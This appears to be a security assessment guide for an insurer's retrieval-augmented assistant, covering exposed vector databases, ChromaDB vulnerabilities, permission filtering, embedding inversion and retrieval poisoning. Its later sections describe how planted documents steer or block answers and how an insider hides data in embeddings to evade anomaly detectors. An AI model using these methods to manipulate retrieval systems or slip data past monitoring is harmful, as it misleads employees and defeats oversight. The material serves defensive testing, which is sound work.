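Repeating the training run would not expose an annotator who favoured a garage, because the new classifier would learn from the same false labels. A comparison of results by garage is better evidence of this favouritism than a perfect set of records. The insurer has little evidence about the base model from records or tests, because most of the publisher's records are missing and scanners find only some triggers. Choosing a publisher that documents its data and training would probably reduce the risk more than running another scanner.

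## Assessing the vector database: exposure, permissions and separation of tenants

The insurer keeps all 300,000 of its assistant's chunks in one vector database, and anyone who can query that database directly can read them. Engineers sometimes treat such a database as harmless, forgetting that it holds the original text as well as the embeddings. Attackers can also recover some text from the embeddings alone. The assessor should therefore start with the checks that any database of personnel files and medical reports would get, then turn to the harder question of whether each employee receives only chunks from documents they are allowed to open.

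### Checking it as a database

Orca Security, which sells cloud security software, looked for vector databases on the public internet and found several that required no login. The databases held home addresses, patients' diagnoses, face-recognition records and cloud access keys. One contained a company's support tickets, in which customers had sent their passwords so that staff could investigate a problem. Orca's researchers used those passwords to log in to the customers' accounts on other platforms.

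Orca's report is good evidence of what an open vector database can contain, but it gives no count, date or description of its search, so it is poor evidence of how many there are. The report compares the situation with 2017, when tens of thousands of MongoDB databases were found open to the public, but we can only guess whether the exposure of vector databases has reached anything like that scale.

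The cause, according to Orca, is that many vector databases come with the login switched off because developers first try them on their own laptops. Somebody then has to remember to switch it on before the project goes live. Ray, the training scheduler that had no login, had a similar problem. Orca adds that people who build RAG systems often know more about machine learning than about securing servers. A developer at the insurer could easily have copied the chunks to a second database for a demonstration, so the assessor runs the tests below on every copy in the inventory.

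| Area | What to look for | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | A login that is off, or that covers only some functions | Call every function without a password, then with a wrong one |
| Network exposure | A public address, or access from the whole office network | Try to connect from the internet, an office computer and an analyst's notebook |
| Administrative keys | One key that can do everything, shared by several programs | On a copy, use the assistant's key to add a chunk, delete a collection and create a user |
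| Encryption | Encrypted disks but readable network traffic | Search for a marked sentence while recording the traffic, then look for the sentence in the recording |
| Backups | Copies that more people can read than the database itself | List everyone who can open a backup, then restore one on an isolated computer |
| Logs | Entries that name the assistant but not the employee | Ask a marked question and find out who asked it and which chunks came back |

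The assistant only needs to search the database, and the program that loads documents only needs to add, replace and delete chunks. If both use the administrator's key, someone who breaks into the assistant can also erase the database. The logs need protection too, because an employee's question about sick leave or a grievance procedure may be as private as any document in the database.

Suppliers offer several kinds of encryption, and each works against a different attacker. Disk encryption protects the data on a stolen disk, but not from someone with a valid key, because the database decrypts the chunks to answer each query. Cisco's *Securing Vector Databases* describes two stronger kinds. Searchable encryption lets a server search data that it cannot decrypt, and homomorphic encryption lets it calculate with encrypted numbers. According to Cisco, homomorphic encryption can slow a system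 down significantly and takes expertise in cryptography to set up.

Cisco's practical example of searchable encryption is a MongoDB feature for encrypted fields. Matching an encrypted customer number is easier than finding the nearest of 300,000 embeddings, so the assessor should ask a supplier which parts of a record its encryption covers. Both methods protect the data from whoever runs the server, but they would not correct a permission mistake at the insurer, because the assistant would decrypt the results for whichever employee asked.

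Some suppliers also let customers control the encryption key, so they can cut off access by withdrawing it. The *Changelog* of Chroma, which develops the vector database ChromaDB, lists this option in December 2025 and private network connections in January 2026. An insurer that pays for customer-controlled keys should withdraw the key on a test copy and time how long searches continue to work.

### ChromaDB and the late identity check

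A tester who sends a request without a password and receives a refusal would normally record a pass. In ChromaDB, an open-source product with about 13 million downloads a month in early 2026, the refusal could come too late. Esteban Tonglet of the security company HiddenLayer described the flaw, CVE-2026-45829, in *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth* (2026). The affected server handled a request in this order:

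1. A client asks the server to create a collection, which is a group of chunks and embeddings stored together. The request names the embedding model to use and includes settings for loading it.
2. The server downloads the model from Hugging Face and loads it. If the settings allow remote code, the server also runs the Python code that came with the model.
3. The server checks who sent the request, finds no valid login and refuses it.

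The program loads the model five lines before it checks identity. The attack looks like a failed request from outside, but before the check runs, an attacker who published the model controls the server process, the passwords in its environment, its keys and every chunk on its disk.

Tonglet attributes the flaw to two mistakes in ChromaDB's server, which checked the client's identity too late and let the client choose any model and any loading settings. The server checked only that each setting was a simple value, such as a number or true or false, so it accepted "true" for the setting that allows remote code. Moving the identity check earlier would correct only the first mistake. HiddenLayer's *Post-Authentication RCE via update_collection* (2026; RCE stands for remote code execution) reports that a logged-in user with permission to update a collection can make the server load a model in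 the same way.

CVE-2026-45829 affects only ChromaDB's Python server, from version 1.0.0. ChromaDB also has a server written in Rust, which does not have this flaw. The usual start command and the official container images have used the Rust server since 1.0.0, so a version number alone does not show whether an installation is vulnerable.

HiddenLayer's best-known figure comes from Tonglet's search of Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, which found that 73% of the exposed ChromaDB instances were running version 1.0.0 or later. The figure does not separate Python servers from Rust ones, and Tonglet does not give the number of instances. SecurityWeek's *Unpatched ChromaDB Vulnerability Can Lead to Server Takeover* reported that roughly 73% of internet-accessible deployments "are affected", which goes beyond the evidence. The true share is probably lower, perhaps much lower.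 The figure also leaves out servers inside company networks, which an intruder could reach with one stolen laptop.

HiddenLayer first wrote to Chroma about the flaw on 17 February 2026. It tried other addresses a week later, went through IT-ISAC, an information-sharing group for the technology industry, on 5 March, and made a last attempt on 16 April. It had received no reply when it published its findings on 18 May. According to SecurityWeek, an independent researcher, Azraelxuemo, claims to have reported the flaw in November 2025 and to have received no reply either.

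Companies still had no corrected release to install in autumn 2026. The newest version on pepy.tech's *chromadb* page, which tracks downloads, was 1.5.9 from 5 May, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-311* (2026) lists that version as affected. The entry in OSV's *Vulnerability Database* reads "No fix available". Versions from 1.0.0 onwards made up at least 76% of a recent quarter's downloads, but that count includes automated installations and does not show whether people run a server, or which one.

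Many programs include ChromaDB as a library and never start its server. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45832*, a page about a related flaw, explains that the company's AI products include a vulnerable version but do not run the Python server as their default interface. A vulnerability scanner that matches package versions would flag them anyway. ChromaDB can also come bundled in another product, so an organization may have it without having chosen it. For each match, the assessor therefore has to find out which program is answering on the network.

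To test a server for the late check, the assessor sends a copy of the system a request that has no login and names a harmless model from the assessor's own account. The assessor ignores the reply and watches the server's outgoing connections to see whether it tries to download the model. If it does, the insurer can follow Tonglet's two recommendations, which are to switch to the Rust server and to accept connections only from the assistant and the loading program. Blocking the server's outgoing traffic to model hubs would also stop this download.

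### Tenants who can open each other's collections

Switching to the Rust server does not solve ChromaDB's problems with separating tenants. HiddenLayer's *Cross-Tenant Data Access via IDOR in Collection Lookup* (2026) describes CVE-2026-45830, which lets any logged-in user read, change or delete another tenant's collection if they have its identifier. This is an insecure direct object reference (IDOR), a common flaw in which anyone who supplies a record's identifier can access the record.

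Each ChromaDB collection has a name and a long identifier. When a request gives only the name, the program looks for a collection of that name belonging to the right tenant. When a request gives the identifier, the program leaves the tenant out of the search because, according to a comment in the code, an identifier already picks out a single collection. The identifier is enough to find the collection, but every operation that reads or writes data uses the same lookup, which does not check whether the collection belongs to the user's tenant.

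Such an identifier is a weak defence, even though nobody could realistically guess it, because programs handle identifiers as addresses rather than secrets. Identifiers tend to end up in log files, error messages and old scripts, and a contractor who once had legitimate access to a collection may still have its identifier.

HiddenLayer found the same flaw in the Rust code, where it is CVE-2026-8828 and goes back to version 1.0.0. Two further flaws affect the permission check. HiddenLayer's *RBAC Authorization Bypass* (2026) describes a flaw in ChromaDB's only built-in version of role-based access control (RBAC), in which users get permissions through roles. It checks whether a user has permission to read but ignores which tenant the permission is for. HiddenLayer's *V1 API Tenant Isolation Bypass via Null Tenant/Database Context* (2026) reports that the product's older interface never passes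 the tenant to the permission check. A company cannot solve this by installing a better permission check, because it cannot turn the older interface off.

HiddenLayer published all four vulnerabilities on 12 June 2026 and rates each 8.8 out of 10 for severity. OSV's *CVE-2026-45830* (2026), last updated on 28 October, lists 1.5.9 as the last affected version and no fixed version.

The assessor can test any vector database for these mistakes by creating two test tenants, each with one collection. Logged in as the first tenant, the assessor tries to read, change and delete the second tenant's collection, once by name and once by identifier, because testing ChromaDB by name alone could lead the assessor to conclude wrongly that the separation works. The assessor repeats these attempts through every interface the product offers, and all of them should fail.

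At the insurer, these flaws would matter mainly for people who connect to the database directly, such as analysts working in notebooks. Other employees reach it only through the assistant, which logs in with its own account whoever is asking. Even a database without flaws could therefore not apply different permissions to a claims handler and a personnel manager, so the insurer has to build that distinction into the assistant.

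### How documents lose their permissions

In the insurer's file system, every document has a list of the people and groups who may open it, often inherited from its folder. The loading program runs under an account that can read all the documents. It copies their text into the vector database, where the file system's rules no longer apply. Unless the program also copies each document's list of permitted readers and attaches it to every chunk, the assistant has no data marking a passage from a disciplinary file as restricted.

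An attached list is correct when the program copies it, but how quickly it goes out of date depends on whether it names groups or individuals. If a chunk's list names the group "personnel managers" and the assistant looks up the group's current members at every question, someone who leaves the group loses access at once. If the list names individuals, that person can still retrieve the chunk until the program loads the document again.

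That may never happen, because loading programs commonly save time by processing only files that have changed since the last run. If a manager restricts a folder of redundancy plans, in many systems the folder's permissions change but the modification date of each file doesn't, so the program skips the files and the old lists remain. Deleted files don't appear among the changed files either, so their chunks stay in the database and the assistant keeps quoting documents that no longer exist.

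Editing a document can also leave old text in the database. If an author shortens a document from 12 chunks to nine, a program that replaces chunks one by one will overwrite the first nine and leave the last three, which may contain the paragraphs the author wanted to remove. It is safer to delete all of a document's chunks before loading the new version.

Stale text can also survive outside the database. Cisco lists a cache of recent answers among the usual parts of a RAG system, which avoids rerunning the language model for a common question. If a personnel manager asks about next year's redundancies and a claims handler asks the same thing an hour later, the cache may supply the manager's answer without a search. The cache has to keep answers separate for people with different permissions and drop an answer when one of its source documents changes. Restoring last month's backup also brings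 back everything that people have deleted since.

### Where to apply the permissions

A company can keep each tenant's chunks in a separate index, the structure that a vector database searches. Alternatively, it can use one shared index and apply permissions before or after the search.

Separate indexes give the strongest protection, because a search in the claims department's index cannot return a personnel file stored in another. They suit a software company whose customers share no data, but are harder to use for employees of one company. The insurer would have to copy every document that two departments share into both indexes, which doubles the number of copies that can go stale, and a disciplinary case that only three people may read would need its own index. The separation also depends on the server. Any logged-in user who had the identifiers of separate ChromaDB collections could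 still access them, so the most sensitive documents may belong on a separate server with its own key.

With filtering before search, each chunk is labelled with the groups that may read it, and the database searches only the chunks that match the employee's groups. The ten results are then the ten closest permitted chunks. This filtering makes the search slower or less accurate, depending on the product. Large vector databases save time by following stored links between neighbouring chunks, and a filter that excludes most chunks can break many of the paths along those links. An assessor should compare the filtered results with a slow, exact search for a few dozen questions, because users will complain if the database misses relevant chunks.

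Users must also be unable to alter the filter. SecureLayer7 (2026), a security-testing company, found two flaws in Spring AI, a framework for building AI applications in Java. The framework put user-supplied text, such as a department name, into a database query without neutralising characters that have a special meaning in the query. A user could therefore rewrite the filter and retrieve documents reserved for others. With one of the supported databases, the same mistake in a delete request could empty the store. SecureLayer7 reported the flaws on 31 December 2025, and the developers released corrected versions on 17 March 2026.

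Applications were vulnerable only if a user's input reached the filter. The insurer can avoid most of this risk by taking the employee's groups from the login record and never from the request. To test this, the assessor changes the department in a request sent from a claims handler's account, then adds quotation marks and other special characters. Each time, the results should stay the same or the assistant should reject the request.

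Filtering after search is the easiest design to add to a finished system. The database returns the ten closest chunks from the whole company's documents, and the assistant discards those the employee is not allowed to see. Because there are only ten chunks to check, the assistant can look up each document's current permissions in the file system, so an outdated permissions list does no harm. However, filtering may leave few chunks or none.

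### The insurer's filter

The insurer filters after search. Suppose a claims handler may see 5% of the 300,000 chunks, or 15,000, and permission has nothing to do with how close a chunk is to the question. If s is the permitted share and the search returns k chunks, an average of s × k survive the filter, and the chance that none survives is

(1 − s)ᵏ

With s = 0.05 and k = 10, an average of 0.5 chunks per search survive. About 60% of searches (0.95¹⁰) leave no chunks, and only about 9% leave two or more. In most cases the assistant would have nothing to answer from, although the database contains thousands of passages the claims handler is allowed to read.

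In practice, the chunks closest to a claims handler's question are more likely to be ones the handler is permitted to read, because claims handlers mostly ask about claims. If 60% of the closest chunks are permitted for such a question, the chance of an empty result falls to 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. This could explain how the design passed the insurer's trials, since each department presumably asked about its own work. Empty results appear later, when a claims handler asks about parental leave and the ten closest chunks are all from personnel files.

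Employees then complain that the assistant finds nothing, and the cautious fix is for an engineer to enlarge the search. A search for 59 chunks has a 95% chance of including at least one permitted chunk, and a search for 200 includes ten on average. The filter stays in place, but with a search for 200, about 190 forbidden chunks pass through the assistant's memory for every question, and perhaps into a log that developers can read.

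A quicker fix is to use the closest chunks unfiltered whenever the filter leaves nothing. The engineer may expect this to happen rarely, but on the figures above it would apply to about 60% of questions, so the insurer would be switching off its permissions for most searches. Treating documents without a reader list as public has a similar effect if the loading program often fails to copy the list. Both changes improve the answers, so people who try the assistant afterwards are unlikely to complain.

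The assessor should read the code that runs when the filter leaves no chunks or finds no reader list, and ask for its change history. In either case, the assistant should say only that it found nothing. If it added that it had hidden four documents, a claims handler who asked about closing a particular office would learn that the company has plans for that office.

The insurer would do better to filter before searching and then check the ten results against the file system. The filter fills the list with chunks the employee should be able to see, and the check catches any whose permissions have changed since the program loaded them.

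### A test with marked documents

Reading the code shows only how access should work, so the assessor also plants documents containing invented facts and tries to retrieve them from accounts that should not have access. If the insurer has 12 departments, the assessor needs a test account in each and a set of documents that employees cannot mistake for real ones.

1. The assessor places one document in each department's restricted folder and lets the normal loading program process it. Each contains a fact that exists nowhere else, such as the repair price of a car part that no manufacturer makes.
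2. Each of the 12 accounts asks about all 12 facts, which makes 144 questions. The 12 questions about a department's own document should succeed and the other 132 should fail.
3. For every question, the assessor checks which chunks the assistant passed to the language model as well as what it answered. A model may receive a forbidden passage and happen not to use it.
4. The assessor removes one account from its group, restricts a second department's folder and cuts the invented fact out of a third department's document. The affected accounts ask again at once, after an hour and after the next loading run.
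5. The assessor deletes all the documents and repeats the successful questions in the same words, which also tests the cache. An administrator then searches the database directly for the invented facts.

The 12 successes in the second step are as important as the 132 failures. If the claims department can't find its own document, perhaps because the program never loaded it, the other 11 accounts' failure to find it isn't evidence that the filter works. The questions should also stay close to the wording of the documents. A vague question might return ten unrelated chunks, and the assessor would wrongly conclude that the filter had blocked the document.

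This test would also expose the fallback to unfiltered chunks. When a claims handler asks about a part that appears only in the personnel department's document, that document is probably the closest match, and the ten chunks may include none that the handler is permitted to see. An assistant with the fallback would then give the invented price.

The fourth and fifth steps measure a delay. Few systems update their index instantly, so the insurer has to decide beforehand how much delay it can accept. An hour might be acceptable for most documents but far too long for a list of planned dismissals. If a marked fact is still retrievable after the next loading run, the program has most likely missed the change, and waiting longer will probably not help.

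Errors are more likely where permissions are unusual, for instance when an employee has shared one file with a single colleague or when one group contains another. Testing with twelve documents in ordinary folders will not find them all, so the assessor should also plant a few documents where permissions are unusual. The assessor should then ask the same questions from an analyst's notebook, which may reach the database without going through the assistant.

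A program can also compare all 300,000 chunks with the file system and list those whose document no longer exists or whose readers have changed. If it finds 3,000 chunks from deleted documents, the loading program is failing to remove them, and the insurer should fix that program before deleting the chunks by hand. If the comparison finds nothing wrong but a test account still retrieves another department's marked document, the reader lists are correct, so the fault is in the filter or the cache.

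## What embeddings reveal and how retrieval can be manipulated

Even if an assistant gives each employee only the chunks they are permitted to read, restricted documents can still leak if the company shares their embeddings. The assistant can also give a wrong answer if somebody has planted a document for that purpose among those everyone may read. Both problems follow from how a vector database compares a question with a chunk.

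### Cosine similarity

Many vector databases compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them. For a question q and a chunk d, it is

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of their lengths, so only their directions affect the score. The score is 1 for two embeddings that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

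Suppose an employee asks what the insurer pays for an hour of bodywork, and the question's embedding is (0.6, 0.8). The chunk with the official tariff is at (0.8, 0.6), and a planted chunk with a false tariff is at (0.5, 0.866). All three have length 1, so the scores are simple sums:

- official chunk: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96
- planted chunk: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.866 ≈ 0.99

The planted chunk ranks first because the score measures only closeness to the question, not whether the text is true or authorized. It even has an advantage over an official tariff, because it can address this one question alone, while the tariff's embedding reflects dozens of rates.

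### How embedding inversion works

*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) points out that many companies assume nobody can turn an embedding back into text. A company that deletes its documents but keeps the embeddings may still hold recoverable text without realising it.

Recovering the text is called embedding inversion. The best-known method, Vec2Text, dates from 2023, and *ctELM* (2026) describes how it works. The attacker first trains two models on texts whose embeddings are known, then runs a loop:

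1. The first model makes an initial guess at the text behind a stolen embedding.
2. The program embeds the guess with the same embedding model that the company used.
3. The second model compares the two embeddings and edits the guess to bring them closer.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops improving.

Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly in its strongest reported setting. Elaasar and Lopes applied the same method to two current commercial embedding models and one older open model. They used 800 texts of each of five kinds, 60 to 80 characters long, and allowed up to five corrections. The table gives the share of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization, for two of the five kinds.

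| Embedding model | Health questions and instructions | General instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base (open) | 14.8% | 11.1% |

These rates are lower than 92%, but the texts and settings were different, so the lower rates are not evidence that newer embeddings are safer. The health texts may have been easier to recover because many use the same wording, such as "What are the symptoms of". Insurance letters also contain many standard phrases. Short pieces of program code were the hardest to recover.

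The insurer's chunks are a few paragraphs long, so the experiment's results don't directly apply to them. Exact recovery is probably much rarer at that length, since the same number of values has to represent far more words. But an attacker may need only a name and a diagnosis. Elaasar and Lopes found that their reconstructions of ordinary prose were close in meaning to the originals, but they did not count how often names or amounts were right. A reconstruction with the wrong claimant's name could still score well on similarity of meaning.

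The attacker in this experiment has the embeddings, knows which model produced them and can use that model to embed their own texts. Anyone can get this access to a commercial model by opening an account. Training the two attack models for OpenAI's embeddings took about 62 hours on five graphics cards, which is well within the means of a criminal group or a determined employee.

Later attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN (2025), which needs a few leaked embeddings and query access to the company's embedding model. The attacker trains a text generator on public data, then learns to convert the company's embeddings to the attacker's own. Zero2Text (2026) needs no training in advance. An ordinary language model generates sentences, and the program keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one.

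Vec2vec, which Rishi Jha and colleagues published in 2025, learns to translate a company's embeddings into those of a model the attacker has. It needs a collection of the company's embeddings but no access to the model that produced them. The researchers could then infer topics and some details of the original texts, though usually not their exact wording. Keeping the name of the embedding model secret is therefore a weak defence.

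### The insurer's embedding export

The insurer's analytics team studies which subjects the company's documents cover and where they overlap. For this, it can export the embeddings of all 300,000 chunks, including those from personnel files that the team is not allowed to read. Whoever set the permissions protected the text but treated the embeddings as technical data. If each embedding has 1,536 numbers of four bytes each, the export is about 1.8 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick.

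An access reviewer would probably approve this, because the analysts have exactly the permission their work requires. They would object only if the company's rules treated an embedding as a copy of the text.

An analyst with the export can learn a lot without inversion software. For example, the analyst could write "The [town] office will close in [month]" for 20 towns and 12 months, embed all 240 sentences and compare them with the embeddings in the export. If one sentence is clearly closer to a personnel chunk than the other 239, the analyst has a good guess at which office will close and when. Long chunks make this harder because their other paragraphs also affect the embedding.

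To test the export, the assessor writes 100 documents with invented names and amounts, half of them single sentences and half as long as a normal chunk. The assessor loads them into a restricted folder, exports their embeddings through an analyst's account, and gives the embeddings, but not the texts, to a colleague, who may use the company's embedding model. The assessor then counts how many names, amounts and exact sentences the colleague recovers.

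If the colleague recovers nothing in a week, that shows only that one person failed with one set of methods. The export is still a finding, because recovery methods are improving and the insurer cannot take back a copy that has left its systems.

### Finding out whether a document is stored

Sometimes a document's existence is itself secret. Membership inference on a document store means finding out whether it contains a particular text. Someone with a copy of a lawyer's letter about a disputed claim could embed the letter and look for a match in the export. If the insurer stores the same text as one chunk, the similarity is almost exactly 1. If the loading program split the letter differently, the score is lower, and the attacker has to try several ways of splitting it.

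An analyst could also take the company's standard grievance letter and fill in one colleague's name after another. The similarity scores would differ only slightly because most of the words are the same, but an exact match with a stored letter would still score highest.

Employees without the export can try this through the assistant, for instance by quoting a sentence and asking how it continues. If the assistant displays similarity scores, they can read the answer from them. Filtering by permission before the search should prevent both methods.

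The assessor can measure this leak with 200 invented documents, tossing a coin for each one to decide whether to load it into a restricted folder. A colleague then receives copies of all 200 and an ordinary employee's account, and tries to identify which were loaded. A colleague who was only guessing would get about 100 right and have about a 2% chance of getting 115 or more. The colleague then tries again with the exported embeddings and will probably get nearly all right.

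### Protecting the embeddings

The most effective defence is to give every embedding the same permissions as the text it came from. This does not reduce retrieval quality because the search does not change. The analytics team can work with embeddings of documents it is allowed to read, and a separate program can give it topic counts for the rest.

Disk encryption does not protect embeddings from someone with permission to export them. Cisco describes searchable and homomorphic encryption, which could keep readable embeddings off the server, but gives no measurements of how these methods affect search quality.

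*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) lists two other defences. One multiplies every embedding by a secret factor. If the factor is a single number, it changes only the lengths of the embeddings, and an attacker can undo it by scaling each one back to length 1. Elaasar and Lopes's attack already works with embeddings of length 1.

The other defence is to add noise, changing each number in an embedding by a small random amount so that the inversion program works towards a slightly wrong target. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026), a preprint that studied noise as part of an attack, comes closest to measuring how much this harms retrieval. Wanger tested 204 reworded questions on a store of 68 chunks. The noise rotated the embeddings by about 29 degrees, but the right chunk still ranked first for 80.4% of questions, compared with 82.8% without noise. It was among the first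 five for 99.5% of questions in both cases.

This loss in retrieval accuracy looks small, but the same noise would probably push more of the right chunks out of the insurer's results, because many of its 300,000 chunks cover similar subjects. Wanger also did not test whether this amount of noise prevents inversion. The insurer would have to test both effects on its own documents by running a few hundred real questions with and without noise, then repeating the inversion test. It should add the noise once and store the result, because an attacker could remove most of the noise by averaging several exports if each had fresh noise.

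### Planted documents

Unlike poisoned training data, a false document in the vector database does not change the language model's weights, and it stops influencing answers once the company removes it from the database and the answer cache. But very few copies of the document are enough to influence the model's answers.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024; USENIX Security 2025) measured how few planted texts an attacker needs. A planted text must be close enough to the question for the search to return it, and its content must lead the language model to the attacker's answer. In the harder version of the attack, the attacker could add texts but could not see the database or query either the embedding model or the language model.

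Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each of 100 questions in each of three collections, and the system retrieved five texts per question. The results with Google's PaLM 2 as the language model were as follows:

| Collection | Genuine texts | Correct answers without the attack | Attacker's answer with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2.7 million | 70% | 97% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5.2 million | 80% | 99% |
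| MS-MARCO (web pages) | 8.8 million | 83% | 91% |

In the smallest collection, five planted texts amount to fewer than two per million. A large collection offers little protection because a planted text competes only with genuine texts on the same subject. The attack also succeeded for 94 to 100% of questions on a copy of Wikipedia divided into 21 million texts. It was less reliable against agents that search several times before answering, with success rates between 52% and 72%.

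The high success rates depend partly on the attacker planting as many texts as the system retrieves, so that nearly everything the language model reads is false. When the system retrieved more than the five planted texts, genuine ones filled the remaining places and the attack succeeded less often. The insurer's assistant retrieves ten chunks, so an employee who planted five would leave room for five genuine ones.

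Three simple defences helped little. Rewording each question before the search reduced the attack's success rate from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. Filtering out high-perplexity texts would have removed many genuine texts along with the planted ones, because a language model had written the false passages in normal prose. Removing exact duplicates had no effect.

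*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) then introduced CorruptRAG, an attack that plants only one text per question. At the insurer, one employee with permission to add one document may therefore be able to carry out the attack. If the assistant also searches customers' letters or garages' estimates, people outside the company can plant documents too.

### Tests under more realistic conditions

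PoisonedRAG's main experiments used a simple search, but many companies first cut documents into chunks and add a reranker. This second model reads the question and each retrieved chunk together, then reorders the chunks. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that both steps weaken existing attacks. At the smallest chunk size tested, the best chunk of a typical PoisonedRAG document kept only about 32% of the whole document's similarity to the question. In the paper's tests, a chunk needed about 70% to get past the reranker reliably.

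This is a little surprising, because PoisonedRAG's original passages contain about 30 words plus the question and would fit into one ordinary chunk. The drop may depend on how Nie and colleagues built their documents. It offers a company limited reassurance, because they also designed an attack whose passages make sense on their own wherever the document is split. Its typical document kept 81% of its similarity at the same chunk size. In the main version of this attack, the attacker had open models of the same type as the company's.

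Other researchers have built filters that check the retrieved texts before the language model reads them, and many report nearly perfect detection. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026), a preprint, examined how 21 published evaluations tested their defences. At least eight used planted texts that contained the target question word for word, as PoisonedRAG's do, and another five used texts with unusual length or repetition. A filter can learn to recognise these features without being able to tell whether a text is false. Twelve of the 21 did not report how many harmless texts the filter would remove at the setting it used.

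Kumar and Sahaym then deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's passages and changed nothing else. The search still returned 93% of the passages, but the share that a filter called RAGuard missed rose from 19% to 76%. They had to rebuild RAGuard because its developers had published no code, so the original might do somewhat better. In another test, they made planted medical texts as long as the genuine ones, and the share that the first stage of a defence called TrustRAG missed rose from zero to 83%.

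Their more useful measurements for a company choosing a filter are how many harmless texts were removed and how long filtering took on a desktop processor without a graphics card.

| Filter | What it does | Harmless texts removed | Delay per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity limit | Removes texts that a small language model predicts badly | 0.3% | 0.5 seconds |
| Duplicate removal | Removes identical and nearly identical texts | 3.9% | Under 0.001 seconds |
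| RAGuard | Checks predictability and closeness to the question | 9.8% | 0.5 seconds |
| TrustRAG, first stage | Groups similar texts and removes suspicious ones | 24.4% | 0.1 seconds |
| Contradiction check | Keeps a set of texts that do not contradict one another | 42.0% | 7.3 seconds |

If these rates held at the insurer, TrustRAG's first stage would remove two or three of ten good chunks, and the contradiction check would remove about four. The perplexity limit removes almost no good texts, but it missed all of PoisonedRAG's original passages for Natural Questions.

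Dahal and Xiong (2026) found in *Prevented is Not Protected* that defences which stopped some attacks also caused new answers of the kind the attacker wanted. A filter might, for example, remove the genuine text that had outweighed a planted one. The usual measure, the overall share of successful attacks, obscures this because the prevented failures and the new ones partly cancel out.

### Documents that make the assistant refuse

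An attacker may want the assistant to give no answer. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) studied "blocker" documents, which make a system respond that it lacks information or that an answer would be unsafe. One planted document is enough to block one question. The search returned these documents for their target questions more than 97% of the time and never for unrelated questions.

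People who would check a surprising answer may accept a refusal, because language models refuse often and a refusal contains no fact to check. A blocked answer would be even easier to overlook at the insurer, where the assistant already returns nothing for many questions because it filters results after the search. Employees would assume it was the usual fault. A manager could, for example, use a blocker document to hide complaints about a department.

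Shafran and colleagues also report that language models with higher safety scores were more vulnerable to the attack, probably because it exploits their tendency to refuse. A company that chose its model by safety score alone could therefore make this problem worse.

The study's main method requires no knowledge of the company's models, but the attacker must know the exact question. The program changes one token at a time, trying 32 alternatives in each round for up to 1,000 rounds. Each alternative requires an edit to the document and a question to the assistant, so the attack could take about 32,000 edits and as many questions. A limit on how often one employee can edit a document, or an alert after the hundredth edit in a day, would stop this version but not the study's two simpler methods, which let an attacker write the document in one attempt.

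### Testing the assistant with planted documents

The assessor makes a copy of the assistant and its database and chooses 50 real employee questions whose answers are in the official documents. The assessor then uses an ordinary employee's account to add false but harmless documents for 25 of the questions, first one per question, then three, then five. Colleagues who have not seen the planted documents write three versions of each question, because an attacker usually cannot control how employees word their questions.

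For each question the assessor records whether a planted chunk reached the language model, its position, and whether the answer was correct, false or a refusal. The other 25 questions show whether the planted documents affect unrelated answers. If the insurer uses a filter, the assessor runs every question four times, with the filter on and off, both with and without the planted documents. The assessor needs all four runs to tell which errors the filter prevents and which it causes.

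The best defence for the insurer is probably to limit sources. For questions about repair tariffs, the assistant could search only the folder that the claims department maintains, where three people can add documents. False tariffs that other employees planted in other folders would then not affect the answer. For other subjects, the assistant could accept at most two of the ten chunks from any one contributor. This would weaken an attack that needs five documents from one account, but CorruptRAG would need only one of those two chunks.

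These limits can also reduce retrieval quality. If the full answer to a question is in four chunks of one long manual, a limit of two removes half of it. The size of the effect depends on how a company's documents are organised, so the assessor runs a few hundred ordinary questions with and without the limit and counts how often the limit excludes the right chunk. Showing employees the source next to each answer doesn't affect retrieval quality, and an employee who sees that a tariff comes from the marketing department may check it.

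### Hiding data inside embeddings

Wanger's preprint is mainly about an insider who uses embeddings to carry data out of a company. Wanger works for ThirdKey, whose researchers developed the defence the preprint recommends, so the results need independent confirmation.

The insider is an engineer who can change the program that creates the embeddings and can read the database's backups. The company's monitoring software would detect confidential documents leaving, but it does not examine lists of numbers such as embeddings. The engineer hides data in small changes to the embeddings, and an accomplice decodes it from a backup. In Wanger's working demonstration, the accomplice also needs the original embeddings for comparison.

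Wanger tested several kinds of change to the embeddings of 68 chunks of invented personnel and financial documents, 16,763 chunks of medical text and 10,002 chunks from the question-and-answer site Quora. Wanger trained two standard anomaly detectors on unaltered embeddings, then tested them on altered ones. The table shows the better detector's AUROC (0.5 is no better than guessing) on the invented documents with OpenAI's largest embedding model.

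| Change to the embeddings | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Slight rotation | 0.50 |
| Slight change in length | 0.40 |
| Weak noise | 0.80 |
| Stronger noise | 1.00 |
| Adding the same amounts to every embedding | 1.00 |

Wanger's figures show that the detectors missed changes in length, although Help Net Security's *Vector embedding security gap exposes enterprise AI pipelines* reports that they catch such changes reliably. The detectors also missed slight rotations with all five embedding models and in all three collections. An attacker who knew how a detector worked could evade it with other changes too, but Wanger did not show that those changes could carry hidden data at the same time.

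The news report also repeats the largest figure in the preprint, 1,920 bytes of hidden data per embedding. Hiding that much data breaks the search, because the altered embeddings no longer resemble the originals. Wanger puts the practical limit at about 290 bytes for an embedding of 3,072 numbers. Even that is hard to hide, since a detector reached an AUROC of about 0.9 at 256 bytes and 1.00 at 512. A detector trained on 6,705 unaltered medical embeddings scored between 0.83 and 0.92 at only 64 bytes.

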